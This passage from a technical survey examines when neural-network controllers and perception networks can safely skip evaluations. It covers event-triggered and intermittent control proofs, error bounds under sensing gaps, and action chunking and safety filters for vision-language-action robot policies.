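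The trigger has a more serious drawback when the goal is to run the network less often. It contains u(x), the command the network would give at the present state, so every check requires a network evaluation. The design therefore saves messages to the actuator but no network evaluations. A simple fix would be to check directly whether V falls at a rate of at least (1 − σ)V under the held command. This test gives the same guarantee, never fires earlier and does not need u(x). It still requires evaluating the network for V, so that network should be much smaller than the controller.

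### Turning the controller off completely

*Stability and Safety through Event-Triggered Intermittent Control* contains a scheme that uses a barrier function h to switch between holding a command and applying zero. It assumes a controller that satisfies

ḣ ≥ −ω(h) − ι(|e|) + d, with d > 0,

where ω and ι are increasing functions that are zero at zero. With a fresh command, h rises at a rate of at least d at the edge of the safe set. The scheme repeats two phases:

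- On: run the controller once and hold its command until ḣ falls to −ω(h) + θd, with θ between 0 and 1, or until a time limit.
- Off: apply zero until ḣ falls to −cω(h). The loop chooses c when it switches off, large enough that this does not happen immediately.

During the first phase, h would rise if it reached zero, so the state cannot leave the safe set. The margin d ensures that h is strictly positive when the controller switches off, which leaves room for the plant to drift. During the second phase, the ordinary barrier condition holds. The loop therefore stays safe in both phases, and the theorem also rules out Zeno behaviour.

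Without the disturbance, the running example satisfies the assumption with h = 1 − x², ω(h) = h and d = 0.91. With c = 1 and θ = 0.5, the network runs when |x| reaches 0.86. The actuator holds the command for 2.4 control periods, during which the state crosses zero and reaches 0.35 on the other side. It then applies zero for 4.9 periods, until |x| is 0.86 again. The network therefore runs once every 7.4 periods. The state stays safe forever but does not converge, so a loop can be safe without being stable. Giving up convergence allows much longer gaps between network runs.

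The theorem requires continuous monitoring. If the loop could check the state only once per period, |x| might be just below 0.86 at one check and 1.03 at the next. A version with periodic checks would need either a margin for how far the state can move between checks or the limit of 0.75 from the strengthened safe set, which also covers the disturbance.

The theorem doesn't require a particular kind of controller, so a neural network qualifies if a verifier can prove the assumed inequality for all safe states and all errors that can occur. The published example uses a small optimisation problem as the controller instead of a network. It applies the stability version of the scheme to keep a spacecraft in orbit around an asteroid, with thruster firings of at most ten seconds. While the thrusters are off, V has to stay below an upper bound that decreases over time, and it did so in simulation.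 However, the proof for the spacecraft depends on an assumption about how errors carry over between two coordinate systems, which the work does not prove.

### Accepting a network's output only if it passes a test

*Physics-Based Communication Compression via Lyapunov-Weighted Event-Triggered Control* (Tariverdi, 2025) uses the direction of the error as well as its size to decide when to transmit. The plant is linear, ẋ = Ax + Bu, with a known stabilizing gain K and a Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx. The loop sends a new command when the part of the error that raises V becomes too large. In 100 simulations of an unstable two-variable plant, this rule needed 82 transmissions on average, compared with 145.3 for the best trigger of the form |e| ≤ σ|x|.

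The controller in those simulations was linear. Tariverdi also proposes the test as a gate for an arbitrary network. The loop accepts the network's command u only if

2xᵀPB(u − u_safe) < σxᵀPx,

where u_safe = −Kxₖ is the last held command of the trusted controller. For small enough σ, the theorem promises convergence whatever the network does. The proof adds up two harmful effects, the outdated measurement and the network's deviation from u_safe, and shows that V still falls.

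That proof needs a linear plant, an exact model and no disturbance, and it assumes the test runs continuously. The last assumption matters because the test only limits commands that increase V. In the running example, at x = 1 just after an update, it accepts u = −3 because this drives the state towards zero. If the actuator holds that command for one control period, the state ends at −1.8. A gate that runs once per control period would also have to check what state the command will produce by the end of the period, as the barrier test in Bb-Simplex does.

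The proof of a minimum time between events covers only the trusted controller's held command, not the commands that the network adds. Tariverdi did not simulate the gate. Like a Simplex architecture, the gate protects the loop from a bad network but does not reduce the number of network evaluations.

### When does a stability proof also prove safety?

Stability describes where the state ends up, while safety restricts where it may go on the way. Suppose the weight on a spring from the earlier example has a little friction and a safe range of 1 on either side of its rest position. If speed v has suitable units, V = x² + v² never rises, and the weight always comes to rest. But if it starts at x = 0.8, moving outwards at v = 0.8, it first swings to almost 1.13, which is outside the safe range.

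If V never rises, the set where V ≤ c, called a level set, is invariant, so the loop is safe if the whole set lies inside the safe set. For the spring, the largest such c is 1. The start above has V = 1.28 and gets no guarantee, while a start at x = 0.8 and v = 0.5 has V = 0.89 and is safe. For V = xᵀPx and a safety limit |aᵀx| ≤ b, the largest level is

c = b² / (aᵀP⁻¹a).

With several limits, the smallest of these values applies.

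A system does not necessarily stay in the region where its stability proof holds. The design in *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2025) guarantees stability within an operating region but does not guarantee that the state remains there. The paper therefore estimates a region of attraction separately, by simulating runs and looking for starting states from which the system leaves the operating region. This search cannot prove that no such states remain.

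Skipping also requires V to stay below c at all times, including between checks. The trigger of Yang and colleagues meets this requirement for an exact model, provided the level set lies in the region where V is proven to decrease. In the intermittent scheme for stability, the ceiling on V must therefore never exceed c.

Disturbances change the condition again, because V cannot fall everywhere when a disturbance keeps pushing the state away from the target. For safety, V only has to fall, or at least not pass c, from states near the edge of the level set. In the running example with V = x² and c = 1, the loop may hold a command v if |1.2x + v| ≤ 0.9. The skipping monitor from the fifth section uses this same test, which requires V to stay at or below c but not to fall at every step.

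For the pendulum of Ma and colleagues, safety means keeping the angle within 0.73 radians. Their stability proof assumes this limit because its bound on the plant's nonlinear part holds only there, so the certified region must also stay within it. When the loop checks the trigger at every step, the proof shows that V always stays below its starting value, but the trigger saves only 7.6 per cent of the network's runs. Checking every four steps saves 77.6 per cent, but V may rise during the three steps in between. A safety proof for the four-step schedule would also need an enclosure of those steps.

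## What if the skipped network is also the one that senses the state?

The monitors and triggers so far rely on having the true state at every check. In a robot that steers by camera, a perception network estimates the state from an image and is often the largest network in the loop. Running it at every step to decide whether to skip would use most of the computing time that skipping could save. Skipping it too leaves the monitor with only an old estimate. EnergyShield avoids this because its car computes a new state estimate on board in every period.

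### Shrinking the skip threshold

Let x̂ be the estimate and ε a bound on its error, so the true state lies between x̂ − ε and x̂ + ε. In the running example, a skip with zero input is safe if |x| ≤ 0.75. The monitor cannot check x itself, so it has to make sure that every possible x passes:

|x̂| ≤ 0.75 − ε.

While sensing is off, the loop can predict the state from the plant model. With zero input, the next estimate is 1.2x̂. The true state becomes 1.2x + w, so the plant multiplies the old error by 1.2 and the disturbance adds up to 0.1:

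next ε = 1.2ε + 0.1.

If the last measurement had an error of at most 0.05, the limits are as follows.

| Steps since the last measurement | Error bound | Largest \|x̂\| that permits one more skip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.458 |
| 3 | 0.450 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 0.640 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.869 | None |

Suppose the measurement gives x̂ = 0.5. The monitor permits one skip, after which the predicted estimate is 0.6. This is above the limit, which is now 0.59, so the loop has to run its networks again. If the loop had measured 0.6 instead of predicting it, the limit would still have been 0.70 and the monitor would have permitted a second skip.

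A prediction adds no new information, so the loop can work out at the start how many blind skips it can make. The limits on the estimate are those in the sixth section's table of safe waiting times, each lowered by 0.05. The loop can make two blind skips if the estimate is at most 0.491, and three if it is at most 0.318.

The error also matters when the controller runs, because it computes −0.7x̂ instead of −0.7x. The next state can then be as large as 0.5|x| + 0.7ε + 0.1. With ε = 0.05, this is at most 0.635, so the interval [−1, 1] is still invariant.

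### Leaving the controller on while the camera is off

If only the perception network takes a lot of computation, the loop can skip it and keep running the controller on the predicted estimate. The error grows exactly as before, because the prediction includes the loop's own commands. But the estimate now halves at every step instead of growing.

Starting from x̂ = 1, the bound on the true state is 0.66, 0.54, 0.58, 0.70 and 0.90 over the next five steps, and it passes 1 at the sixth. One image is therefore enough for five control steps from anywhere in the safe set. With zero input, no skip would be allowed from an estimate above 0.70. Better commands cannot extend the five steps to six, because by the sixth step the possible states are too spread out to fit inside the safe set.

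Chen, Bell and colleagues (2018), in *A Switched Systems Approach to Path Following with Intermittent State Feedback*, derived a time limit of this kind for nonlinear plants. Their robot follows a path through an area where it cannot measure its state, and has to return regularly to an area where it can. The longest permitted time without feedback is

Δt = (1/λ) · ln[ (V_M + d²/2λ) / (V + d²/2λ) ].

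V is half the sum of the squared tracking and estimation errors when feedback stops, and V_M is the largest value of V the designer allows. The disturbance is at most d, and λ is 2c + 1, where c is an upper bound on how fast the plant's motion changes with the state. If the running example has no tracking error and its estimation error may grow from 0.05 to 0.292, the formula gives 1.73 control periods, while the true answer is 2.

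The robot also doesn't know exactly where it is when it returns to the area with feedback, so Chen and colleagues plan a route that goes at least 2√V_M deep into that area. Their controller is a formula, not a network, and their theorem bounds the errors but doesn't show that the robot avoids an unsafe set.

The proof can also account for drift by adjusting the map. With every camera frame, *Certifiably-Correct Mapping for Safe Navigation Despite Odometry Drift* (2025) shrinks the regions marked as safe by the position error added since the previous frame. The robot can still plan with the ordinary map, as long as it checks for collisions using the map with the shrunken safe regions.

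### Verifying a network against the worst possible error

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, treat the estimation error as an opponent that tries to make the loop fail. Let l(x) be a function that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones. The method computes

V(x, t) = the lowest value of l between time t and the horizon T, under the worst errors and disturbances.

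If V(x, t) is positive, a loop in state x at time t stays safe until T. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation describes how V changes backwards in time, and a solver computes V on a grid of states. At each grid point, the solver needs the worst command the controller could give for any estimate within the error bound. For a neural network, α,β-CROWN provides a range of commands, and the solver uses the worst one in that range.

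In the main test, a rover drives at 1 metre per second around obstacles in the dark. Turning on its headlights resets its error to zero but uses a lot of energy. With the lights off, the error bound grows by 0.1 metres per second in each position coordinate and by 0.02 radians per second in heading. The controller is a network that imitates a predictive controller. Bounding its commands took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and solving for V took another 20 seconds.

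Lin and colleagues then computed how long the rover can leave its lights off:

1. Find all states from which the rover could crash even with the lights on.
2. Treat these states as the new unsafe set.
3. For each starting state, find the earliest time at which the growing error could take the rover into that set.

This is a safe waiting time for sensing that accounts for both a neural network controller and a growing error. It was slightly shorter for the network than for the predictive controller the network imitates. The waiting times depend on the assumed growth rates and on the headlights removing the error completely. A strict proof would also have to bound the solver's numerical error.

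The controller never stops in this test, but the same method could treat holding a command as another source of error, because a held command is computed from an old state. The rover can move 1 metre per second, so holding a command would make the position error grow ten times faster than driving without lights does.

In a simpler test with a fixed error bound, Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV, one of the tools from the competition in the first section. NNV's set of possibly unsafe starting states was 1.9 times larger for a half-second horizon and 3.2 times larger for 2.5 seconds. However, the Hamilton-Jacobi method needs a grid, which already has 100 million points for the rover's three state variables and time.

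### Does a proof for every delay cover skipping?

A command based on an old state is also a delayed command. Montazeri and Siami (2025), in *Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks*, prove stability for any constant delay, however long. Their plant is

ẋ(t) = A₀x(t) + A₁x(t − τ) + BΦ(Cx(t − τ)),

where Φ is the network and τ the delay. The proof requires a positive system, meaning one whose state variables never become negative if they start at zero or above. It bounds the whole network between two linear functions, γ₁y ≤ Φ(y) ≤ γ₂y, and makes three demands:

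- B and C have no negative entries, and neither does A₀ off its diagonal.
- A₁ + Bγ₁C has no negative entries, so the delayed terms cannot push a variable below zero.
- The system ẋ = (A₀ + A₁ + Bγ₂C)x is stable.

In the published example, where the network's output lies between −3y and −2.44y, these checks took about 0.00005 seconds. An alternative method based on matrix inequalities took 2.22 seconds for one version of the problem and could not certify another.

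The second demand excludes most loops in which only the controller is delayed. In the example, the plant has a delayed term, with every entry of A₁ equal to 3, and the network cancels most of it. If the plant reacts without delay, A₁ is zero, so a network that pushes the state back towards zero violates the demand. The running example is such a loop. If its controller acted continuously, the loop would become unstable at a delay of about 2.1 control periods, so no proof could cover every delay.

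The theorem also doesn't cover a delay that grows during skips. While the actuator holds a command, the command's age increases by one second per second until the next update, when it drops. The proof requires a constant delay τ because it differentiates an integral over the last τ seconds. The theorem proves stability only from non-negative starting histories, and despite the paper's title, it doesn't check whether the system avoids an unsafe set.

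### Where could an error bound come from?

Proofs often take the error bound as given. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of cyber-physical systems, finds that safety guarantees often leave their assumptions about perception underspecified. *GUARDIAN* (2026), a safety filter for systems with neural state estimators, assumes a fixed error bound for each state variable, which the designer sets and verifies by calibration after training. If calibration only records the largest error in a set of tests, a new image can produce a larger one.

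Geometry can give a stronger bound when the camera looks at an object of known shape. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) divides the possible camera positions and orientations into boxes. For each box, the method computes in advance every pixel that the object could cover. When an image arrives, it discards the boxes that could not have produced the image and narrows down the rest. The remaining region is certain to contain the true position, provided that at most a set number of pixels are wrong and none are missing along the object's edges.

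Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, use similar geometry to train a perception network with a proven error limit. The object must be fully visible, and camera positions that produce the same image must be close together. The robot may turn away from the object while the network is skipped, so a skipping proof that uses this limit has to show that the object is still fully visible from every state the robot could have reached.

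### What does a statistical bound guarantee?

For ordinary scenes without a known object, the available bounds are usually statistical, and a common way to get them is conformal prediction. It sorts N errors from calibration runs and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its error stays below this value with probability at least 1 − α.

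In a control loop, the bound must hold at every step of a run. The simple solution is to divide the permitted failure probability among the steps, but this takes a lot of data. For a 5 per cent failure probability over 90 steps, each step gets about 0.056 per cent, and the bound is infinite with fewer than 1,799 calibration runs.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the state space into regions instead. They record each run's largest error in each region, compute one bound per region, and pass the bounds to a reachability tool. In one test, a simulated car had to build up momentum in a valley to climb a hill. One network estimated the car's position from images, and another controlled it. With seven regions and 1,500 runs for the final calibration, the total width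 of the reachable sets was 4.36, compared with 5.51 for the best time-varying bounds. Verification took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the time-varying bounds.

The errors stayed within the seven-region bounds in 95.2 per cent of 2,000 new runs, close to the target of 95. But the proof for a skipping monitor requires the bound to hold at every step, forever. If each run has a 95 per cent chance of staying within the bounds and the runs are independent, the chance that 20 runs all do so is 36 per cent. The proof no longer covers a run once an error exceeds the bounds, though such an error does not necessarily cause an accident.

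The percentage also applies to single images rather than to a whole run. Lin and colleagues used their method to prove that the taxiing aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds, assuming that the errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68 per cent of those in a set of test images. If the errors were independent, 200 images in a row would all stay within those bounds only 53 per cent of the time.

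Skipping can invalidate a previously correct statistical error bound. Geng and colleagues collect their data with the same controller that the loop will use, because the controller determines which states the loop visits and which images the camera records. A loop that starts skipping will drift into other states, where the errors may be larger, so the designer has to calibrate with the skipping rule switched on. But the rule's threshold depends on the error bound, so neither can be set before the other. The designer can instead guess a bound, fix the rule, and then check on new runs that the calibrated bound is no larger than the guess.

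### Estimates that are both late and inaccurate

*Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of fault tolerance in cyber-physical systems, finds that researchers concentrate on corrupted values and study timing faults much less. The two are connected because a late estimate is also less accurate. In the running example, suppose a perception network has an error of 0.05 but takes two periods to process an image. The loop can use the plant model to update the result, but the error bound rises to 0.292, so a network with an error of 0.2 and no delay would be better. If the slow network took only one period, its bound would be 0.16 and it would be the better choice.

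Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off for a simulated racing car. A small network on board took 0.02 seconds and had an error of 42.5 per cent, while a larger one in the cloud took 0.2 seconds, including transmission, and had an error of 21.1 per cent. Over 500 runs each, the average tracking error was 114 with the small network, 41 with the large one and 27 with a controller that combined both. In other tests with shorter delays, the cloud network alone was sometimes best.

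These results come from simulations with random errors and linear controllers. Xu and colleagues also compute reachable sets for bounded sensing errors, but there they assume every command arrives on time.

For a small system, the combined proof can be short. Suppose the running example's perception network follows a (2,3) constraint, starting with a successful measurement, while its controller runs at every step on the predicted estimate. The error bound never exceeds 0.292, so the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.292 + 0.1 = 0.804. The loop therefore stays safe forever from any state in the safe set. When the same constraint applied to the controller instead, with zero input at skipped steps, no starting state was safe.

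## Do these proofs reach robot policies that plan many actions per call?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands for a robot. Most VLAs are too slow to run at every control step. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of π₀, a VLA that takes 76 milliseconds per run on a powerful graphics card. A robot with a control period of 20 milliseconds would need almost four commands in that time.

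VLAs therefore usually output an action chunk, a list of commands for the next several steps. The prediction horizon is the length of the list, and the execution horizon is the number of commands the robot carries out before the next call. *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that π₀ predicts 50 actions and executes 16 or 25 of them, depending on the robot.

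Running a policy that plans a chunk of actions per call is a form of intermittent control. After the first command of a chunk, every step until the next call is a skipped step, and the skip input is the next command in the stored sequence. The policy also uses no camera images during those steps, so the loop skips sensing as well as control.

### How far can a stored plan carry the running example?

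Suppose the running example's network outputs a list of commands instead of one. It predicts future states with the plant model, leaving out the disturbance, and multiplies the current state and each predicted state by −0.7 to get the commands. From x = 1, it predicts the states 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, ... and outputs the commands −0.7, −0.35, −0.175, ...

The error between the true state and the prediction starts at zero. No command in the list responds to this error, so each step makes it 1.2 times the old error plus 0.1, the same rule as for the estimation error in the previous section.

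| Step | Planned state | Largest error | Largest possible \|x\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.364 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.537 | 0.599 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.744 | 0.775 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.993 | 1.009 |

With chunks of up to five steps, the system stays safe forever from every start in [−1, 1], because each chunk ends inside that interval. Five-step chunks allow four skips per run, compared with one for zero or held input. With six-step chunks, no start is safe forever. Even from x = 0, the first chunk can end at 0.993 and the second at 1.009.

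A better plan would help only a little. If the first command were −1.2x and the rest were zero, the planned state would be zero after the first step, and the system would stay safe for six steps. No plan can keep the system safe for seven steps, because by then the disturbance can drive two runs with the same start and commands 2.58 apart, and the safe set is only 2 wide.

The safety of the longer gap also depends on an accurate model. If the state grows by 25 per cent per step instead of the modelled 20, it can reach 1.053 by the end of a five-step chunk, whereas it never exceeds 0.65 after the first step if the network runs at every step. With the correct model, the loop tolerates disturbances of up to 0.13 with five-step chunks and up to 0.5 when the network runs at every step.

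A VLA makes this calculation much harder. It learns its action chunks by imitating demonstrations, usually human ones, so there is no explicit plant model whose error an engineer could bound.

### What happens while the network is computing?

In synchronous inference, the robot finishes its current chunk of commands and then waits for the next one. In asynchronous inference, it continues with the old chunk while the network computes the new one. This avoids the pause, but the observation used to compute the new chunk is out of date by the time the chunk arrives.

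Wang and colleagues describe two problems that asynchronous inference makes worse. Consecutive chunks may follow different plans, each reasonable by itself, so the robot jerks when it switches from one to the next. The first commands of the new chunk also go unused, because the robot was still following the old chunk when they were due, and the remaining commands assume that the robot carried them out.

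The second problem can make the running example unsafe. Suppose the loop takes a new measurement every four steps and the network needs one step to compute. During that step, the loop applies the old chunk's fifth command, then switches to the new chunk at its second command. From x = 1, the state can reach 1.22 at step eight. If the network instead includes the old command in its prediction, the state never exceeds 0.79 after the first step. The delay still uses one of the five safe steps, so the execution horizon can be at most four.

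To fix the mismatch, Wang and colleagues train the policy with simulated delays and ignore its errors on commands that would arrive too late to use. They measure the delay in whole control periods, rounded down, so a 76-millisecond delay counts as three 20-millisecond periods. A safety proof would have to round up to four periods.

### How the execution horizon affects success

The results here are measured success rates, not proofs. Liang and colleagues tested the VLA GR00T N1.5 in simulation with five fixed execution horizons. They ran each of 24 kitchen tasks (RoboCasa) 100 times and each of 40 other household tasks (LIBERO) 50 times.

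| Actions executed per call | RoboCasa | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0% | 90.2% |
| 4 | 56.2% | 92.6% |
| 8 | 61.2% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 60.2% | 94.2% |
| 16 | 59.7% | 94.1% |

The robot did worse when it took new observations more often, which is odd from a control theory perspective. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to the human demonstrations used for training. People act partly from memory, while most policies see only the last one or two camera frames. If a person paused before grasping, the policy cannot tell from two frames how long it has already paused, so it may pause again at every call. A long chunk of actions can include both the end of the pause and the start of the grasp, so the robot starts grasping before the policy is called again.

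They trained policies that saw two frames and predicted 15 actions, then varied the number of actions executed per call (the execution horizon) from 1 to 15 on four simulated tasks. Policies trained on human demonstrations did best at intermediate horizons. Policies trained on automated demonstrators, whose actions depended only on what the policy could see, did best at or near one action per call. When they added pauses and other hidden habits to one automated demonstrator, the best horizon became longer.

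An older explanation is that the policy can drift into situations absent from its training data each time it is called. Zeng and colleagues found that this matters when data is scarce. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations from an automated demonstrator did best at four actions per call, but with 200 or more demonstrations, the advantage of taking more actions per call largely disappeared.

If missing memory is the problem, giving the policy more frames should make short horizons work. Results from two real-robot tasks support this, with 20 trials per setting.

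| Task and frames seen | 2 actions per call | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour out one pill, 2 frames | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pour out one pill, 8 frames | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Slip paper into a bag, 2 frames | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Slip paper into a bag, 8 frames | 85% | 70% | 55% |

The samples are small, but the pattern matches the simulations.

None of those tasks involved objects that move by themselves. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the VLA π₀.₅ on moving objects, including cubes on a conveyor belt. Again, calling the policy more often did not always help. An early version of the trained policy did best at 5 actions per call, with 71 per cent success, and a later version did best at 15, with 67 per cent. The later version barely moved at the start of each chunk, so frequent calls kept returning it to that slow start.

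Waiting reduced success more on the conveyor. At 10 actions per call, the synchronous policies succeeded in 20 per cent of trials and the asynchronous methods in 60 to 75 per cent. On the fast belt, carrying out 30 actions per second instead of 20 raised the best method's success from 13 to 93 per cent, although with only 15 trials per setting. A cube moving at 5 centimetres per second travels 2.5 centimetres during 10 actions at the lower rate and 1.7 centimetres at the higher one. The observation's age in seconds matters here, as it does in the margins for sampled barrier functions, and the number of actions alone does not give that age.

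### Can the policy tell when its plan has gone stale?

Several methods choose the execution horizon at each call. Liang and colleagues base the choice on entropy, a measure of how much the model's possible plans disagree. The model generates several chunks from the same observation, and the method computes the average entropy of the first h actions for every h. It ends the chunk just before the action that would raise this average most, subject to a minimum length.

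This reached 62.0 per cent on RoboCasa and 95.0 per cent on LIBERO. Those scores are 2.3 and 0.9 percentage points above the default of 16 actions, but only 0.8 and 0.3 points above the best fixed horizon, which could easily be chance. In the conveyor tests, Li and colleagues' version of the method never beat the best fixed horizon. Generating extra chunks delayed the next command, and the model's confidence could be high even when the cube was about to move away.

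Other methods look for different signs:

- AutoHorizon uses the model's attention, meaning how strongly the actions in a chunk draw on one another, to estimate how far ahead its predictions are useful. *PACE* (2026), which describes that method, instead calls the model again at points where the planned motion slows down.
- Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ChunkTrust*, combine two scores: how steady the plan remains while the model generates it, and how smoothly it continues the robot's recent motion. The method remembers which lengths scored well earlier in the task, and a small extra network can learn these preferences in advance. Without that network, it raised π₀.₅'s success by 6.8 percentage points over 50 simulated tasks.

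The slow points that PACE looks for often mark a change of activity, such as from approaching to grasping. In *When to Switch*, Yu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that errors within a chunk spike at such changes and that the spikes grow with chunk length. They train the model to predict when the changes will come, so that it can execute longer chunks instead of stopping early.

These signs are too weak for a safety proof. In 1,600 simulated runs with 50 actions per call, Huang and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the runs that both scores rated high-risk failed, but so did 50 per cent of those that both rated low-risk. They state that their combined score is not a calibrated probability of success. Entropy would also not reveal the danger in the running example, because the network there always produces the same plan from the same state. Sampled plans would never differ, even at the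 unsafe sixth step.

Methods that fix the chunk length when they call the network work like self-triggers, so they cannot react to a disturbance that arrives later. *CheckVLA* (2026) adds an event trigger. A separate network predicts what the robot should observe if the chunk goes to plan, and a large enough mismatch with the actual observations causes a new call before the chunk ends. Its statistical calibration limits interventions in runs that would have succeeded anyway, but a safety proof needs a limit on missed alarms, which the calibration does not provide.

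### Fewer decisions, but harder ones

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, prove a limit on how often a policy can complete a long task. Let γₜ be the highest probability, over all states from which the goal is still reachable in t steps, that the policy picks an action that keeps it reachable. Then

probability of success ≤ γ₁ · γ₂ · … · γ_T.

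If every factor is 0.99 and the task takes 100 steps, the limit is 37 per cent. With chunks of ten actions, the product has only ten factors. The limit is then 60 per cent if each chunk is good with probability 0.95, but 20 per cent if that probability is 0.85. Chunking gives the same limit as single steps when the probability is about 0.90.

Each factor tends to fall as chunks get longer, because a longer chunk has to commit to one of several routes, has to stay within tight tolerances for more steps in a row, and drifts without feedback. Soh and Lim conclude that some intermediate length is best, which fits the measured success rates. They also suggest this is why many robots predict a long chunk but execute only its beginning.

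A second theorem concerns the choice between routes. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and every action in between causes a collision. Many VLAs turn random noise into actions through a continuous function. If such a model sometimes goes left and sometimes right, some noise values must produce an action in between, so it has a positive probability of collision. More training data cannot remove this risk, but making a separate discrete choice between left and right can.

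The first proof puts an upper bound on task success, and the second shows that some policies must sometimes fail, so neither certifies that a robot is safe.

### A formal guarantee that does not trust the network

At least one formal safety guarantee exists for chunked policies. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) put a filter between the policy and a robot arm that works near people.

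1. Turn the part of the chunk to be executed into a smooth path that respects the arm's limits on speed and acceleration.
2. At each safety step, up to 1,000 times a second, measure where people and objects are. Plan a trial motion that follows the path a little further and then brakes to a stop along it.
3. Compute all the space that the arm and each object could occupy during the trial motion. If the safety rule holds throughout, carry out the next piece of the path. If it does not, carry out the braking part of the last trial motion that passed.

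One version of the safety rule requires the arm to be stationary whenever it could touch a person. The other allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below an injury threshold. The proof is by induction, like the one for the skipping monitor. The arm starts safe and always has a verified stop available, so the proof holds however the network chose the chunk, and even if the next chunk is late.

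The guarantee assumes known limits on the arm's tracking error, on measurement errors and delays, and on how fast people and objects can move. It covers contact only with objects the system measures, which excludes an untracked glass on the table.

The team tested the filter on three tasks: sorting blocks beside a person, taking blocks from a moving hand, and feeding. The measured feeding runs used a printed face. Most runs used a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a chunk of actions, and one set used SmolVLA, a small VLA. The robot executed six actions per call, or about 0.2 seconds of motion, and one safety check took 0.2 milliseconds. The figures below are averages over four sets of 30 runs.

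| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 79% | 80% |
| Task completed without breaking the safety rule | 0% | 80% |
| Time spent breaking the rule | 56% | 0% |

The first column shows that a success rate is no substitute for a safety result, because every completed run without the filter broke the rule at some point.

Staying on the planned path also helps the policy finish its task. In the sorting test, the policy completed 80 per cent of runs with the braking filter and 43 per cent with a barrier-function filter, which steered the arm away from the person and into positions that the demonstrations did not cover. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses the same problem by collecting more varied demonstrations. In simulation, the braking filter lowered average success from 91 to 70 per cent even with braking turned off. Römer and colleagues attribute most of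 this loss to converting hand positions into joint angles.

An earlier filter, *RAIL* (2024), also used reachable sets and had no collisions in its tests. But it has to predict what the policy will observe after each action, which is difficult with camera images.

Other methods apply a barrier condition to the whole chunk. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) starts from the condition

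B(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) B(present state), with γ at most 1,

where B is a barrier function, and extends it to a known list of future actions. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) filters entire chunks in a similar way, and in a real test its robot arm went around a bottle and finished the task.

Such a check depends on the accuracy of the predicted states. In the running example with B = 1 − x², the planned states move steadily towards zero, so a chunk of any length passes, but the true state can still leave the safe set at step six. A sound check has to shrink the safe set at each future step by the largest possible prediction error. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* describes a shield that rejects any candidate chunk that breaks a hard constraint, however highly the learned components rate it. The paper does not call this a certificate of physical safety, because there may be hazards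 outside its model.

### What would a guarantee for other robots need?

Römer and colleagues' proof relies on a robot arm being able to stop and stay stopped. A more general guarantee for chunked policies would need three things.

1. A plant model with a known error. It does not have to be the model that produced the chunk, because a checker can predict the effect of any list of commands.
2. A bound on disturbances, including how other objects may move. Together with the model error, this determines how quickly the true state can depart from the plan.
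3. A monitor that measures the state during the chunk and can interrupt it. In the running example, the skipping monitor's test for a held command, |1.2x + v| ≤ 0.9, also works for a stored command v. In the worst case, the state is 0.775 after five steps and the sixth command gives 0.909, so the monitor would stop the chunk just in time. In milder conditions, the chunk could continue.

An interrupted robot also needs a command it can execute immediately, because calling π₀ again takes about four control periods. An arm can brake during that wait. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm sets a VLA-controlled arm's motion command to zero and locks its joints, which gives up the task for safety. A robot that has to balance, like the pendulum from the first section, cannot stop this way. It needs a fast fallback controller, and the monitor has to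 interrupt the chunk while the state is still inside that controller's invariant set.
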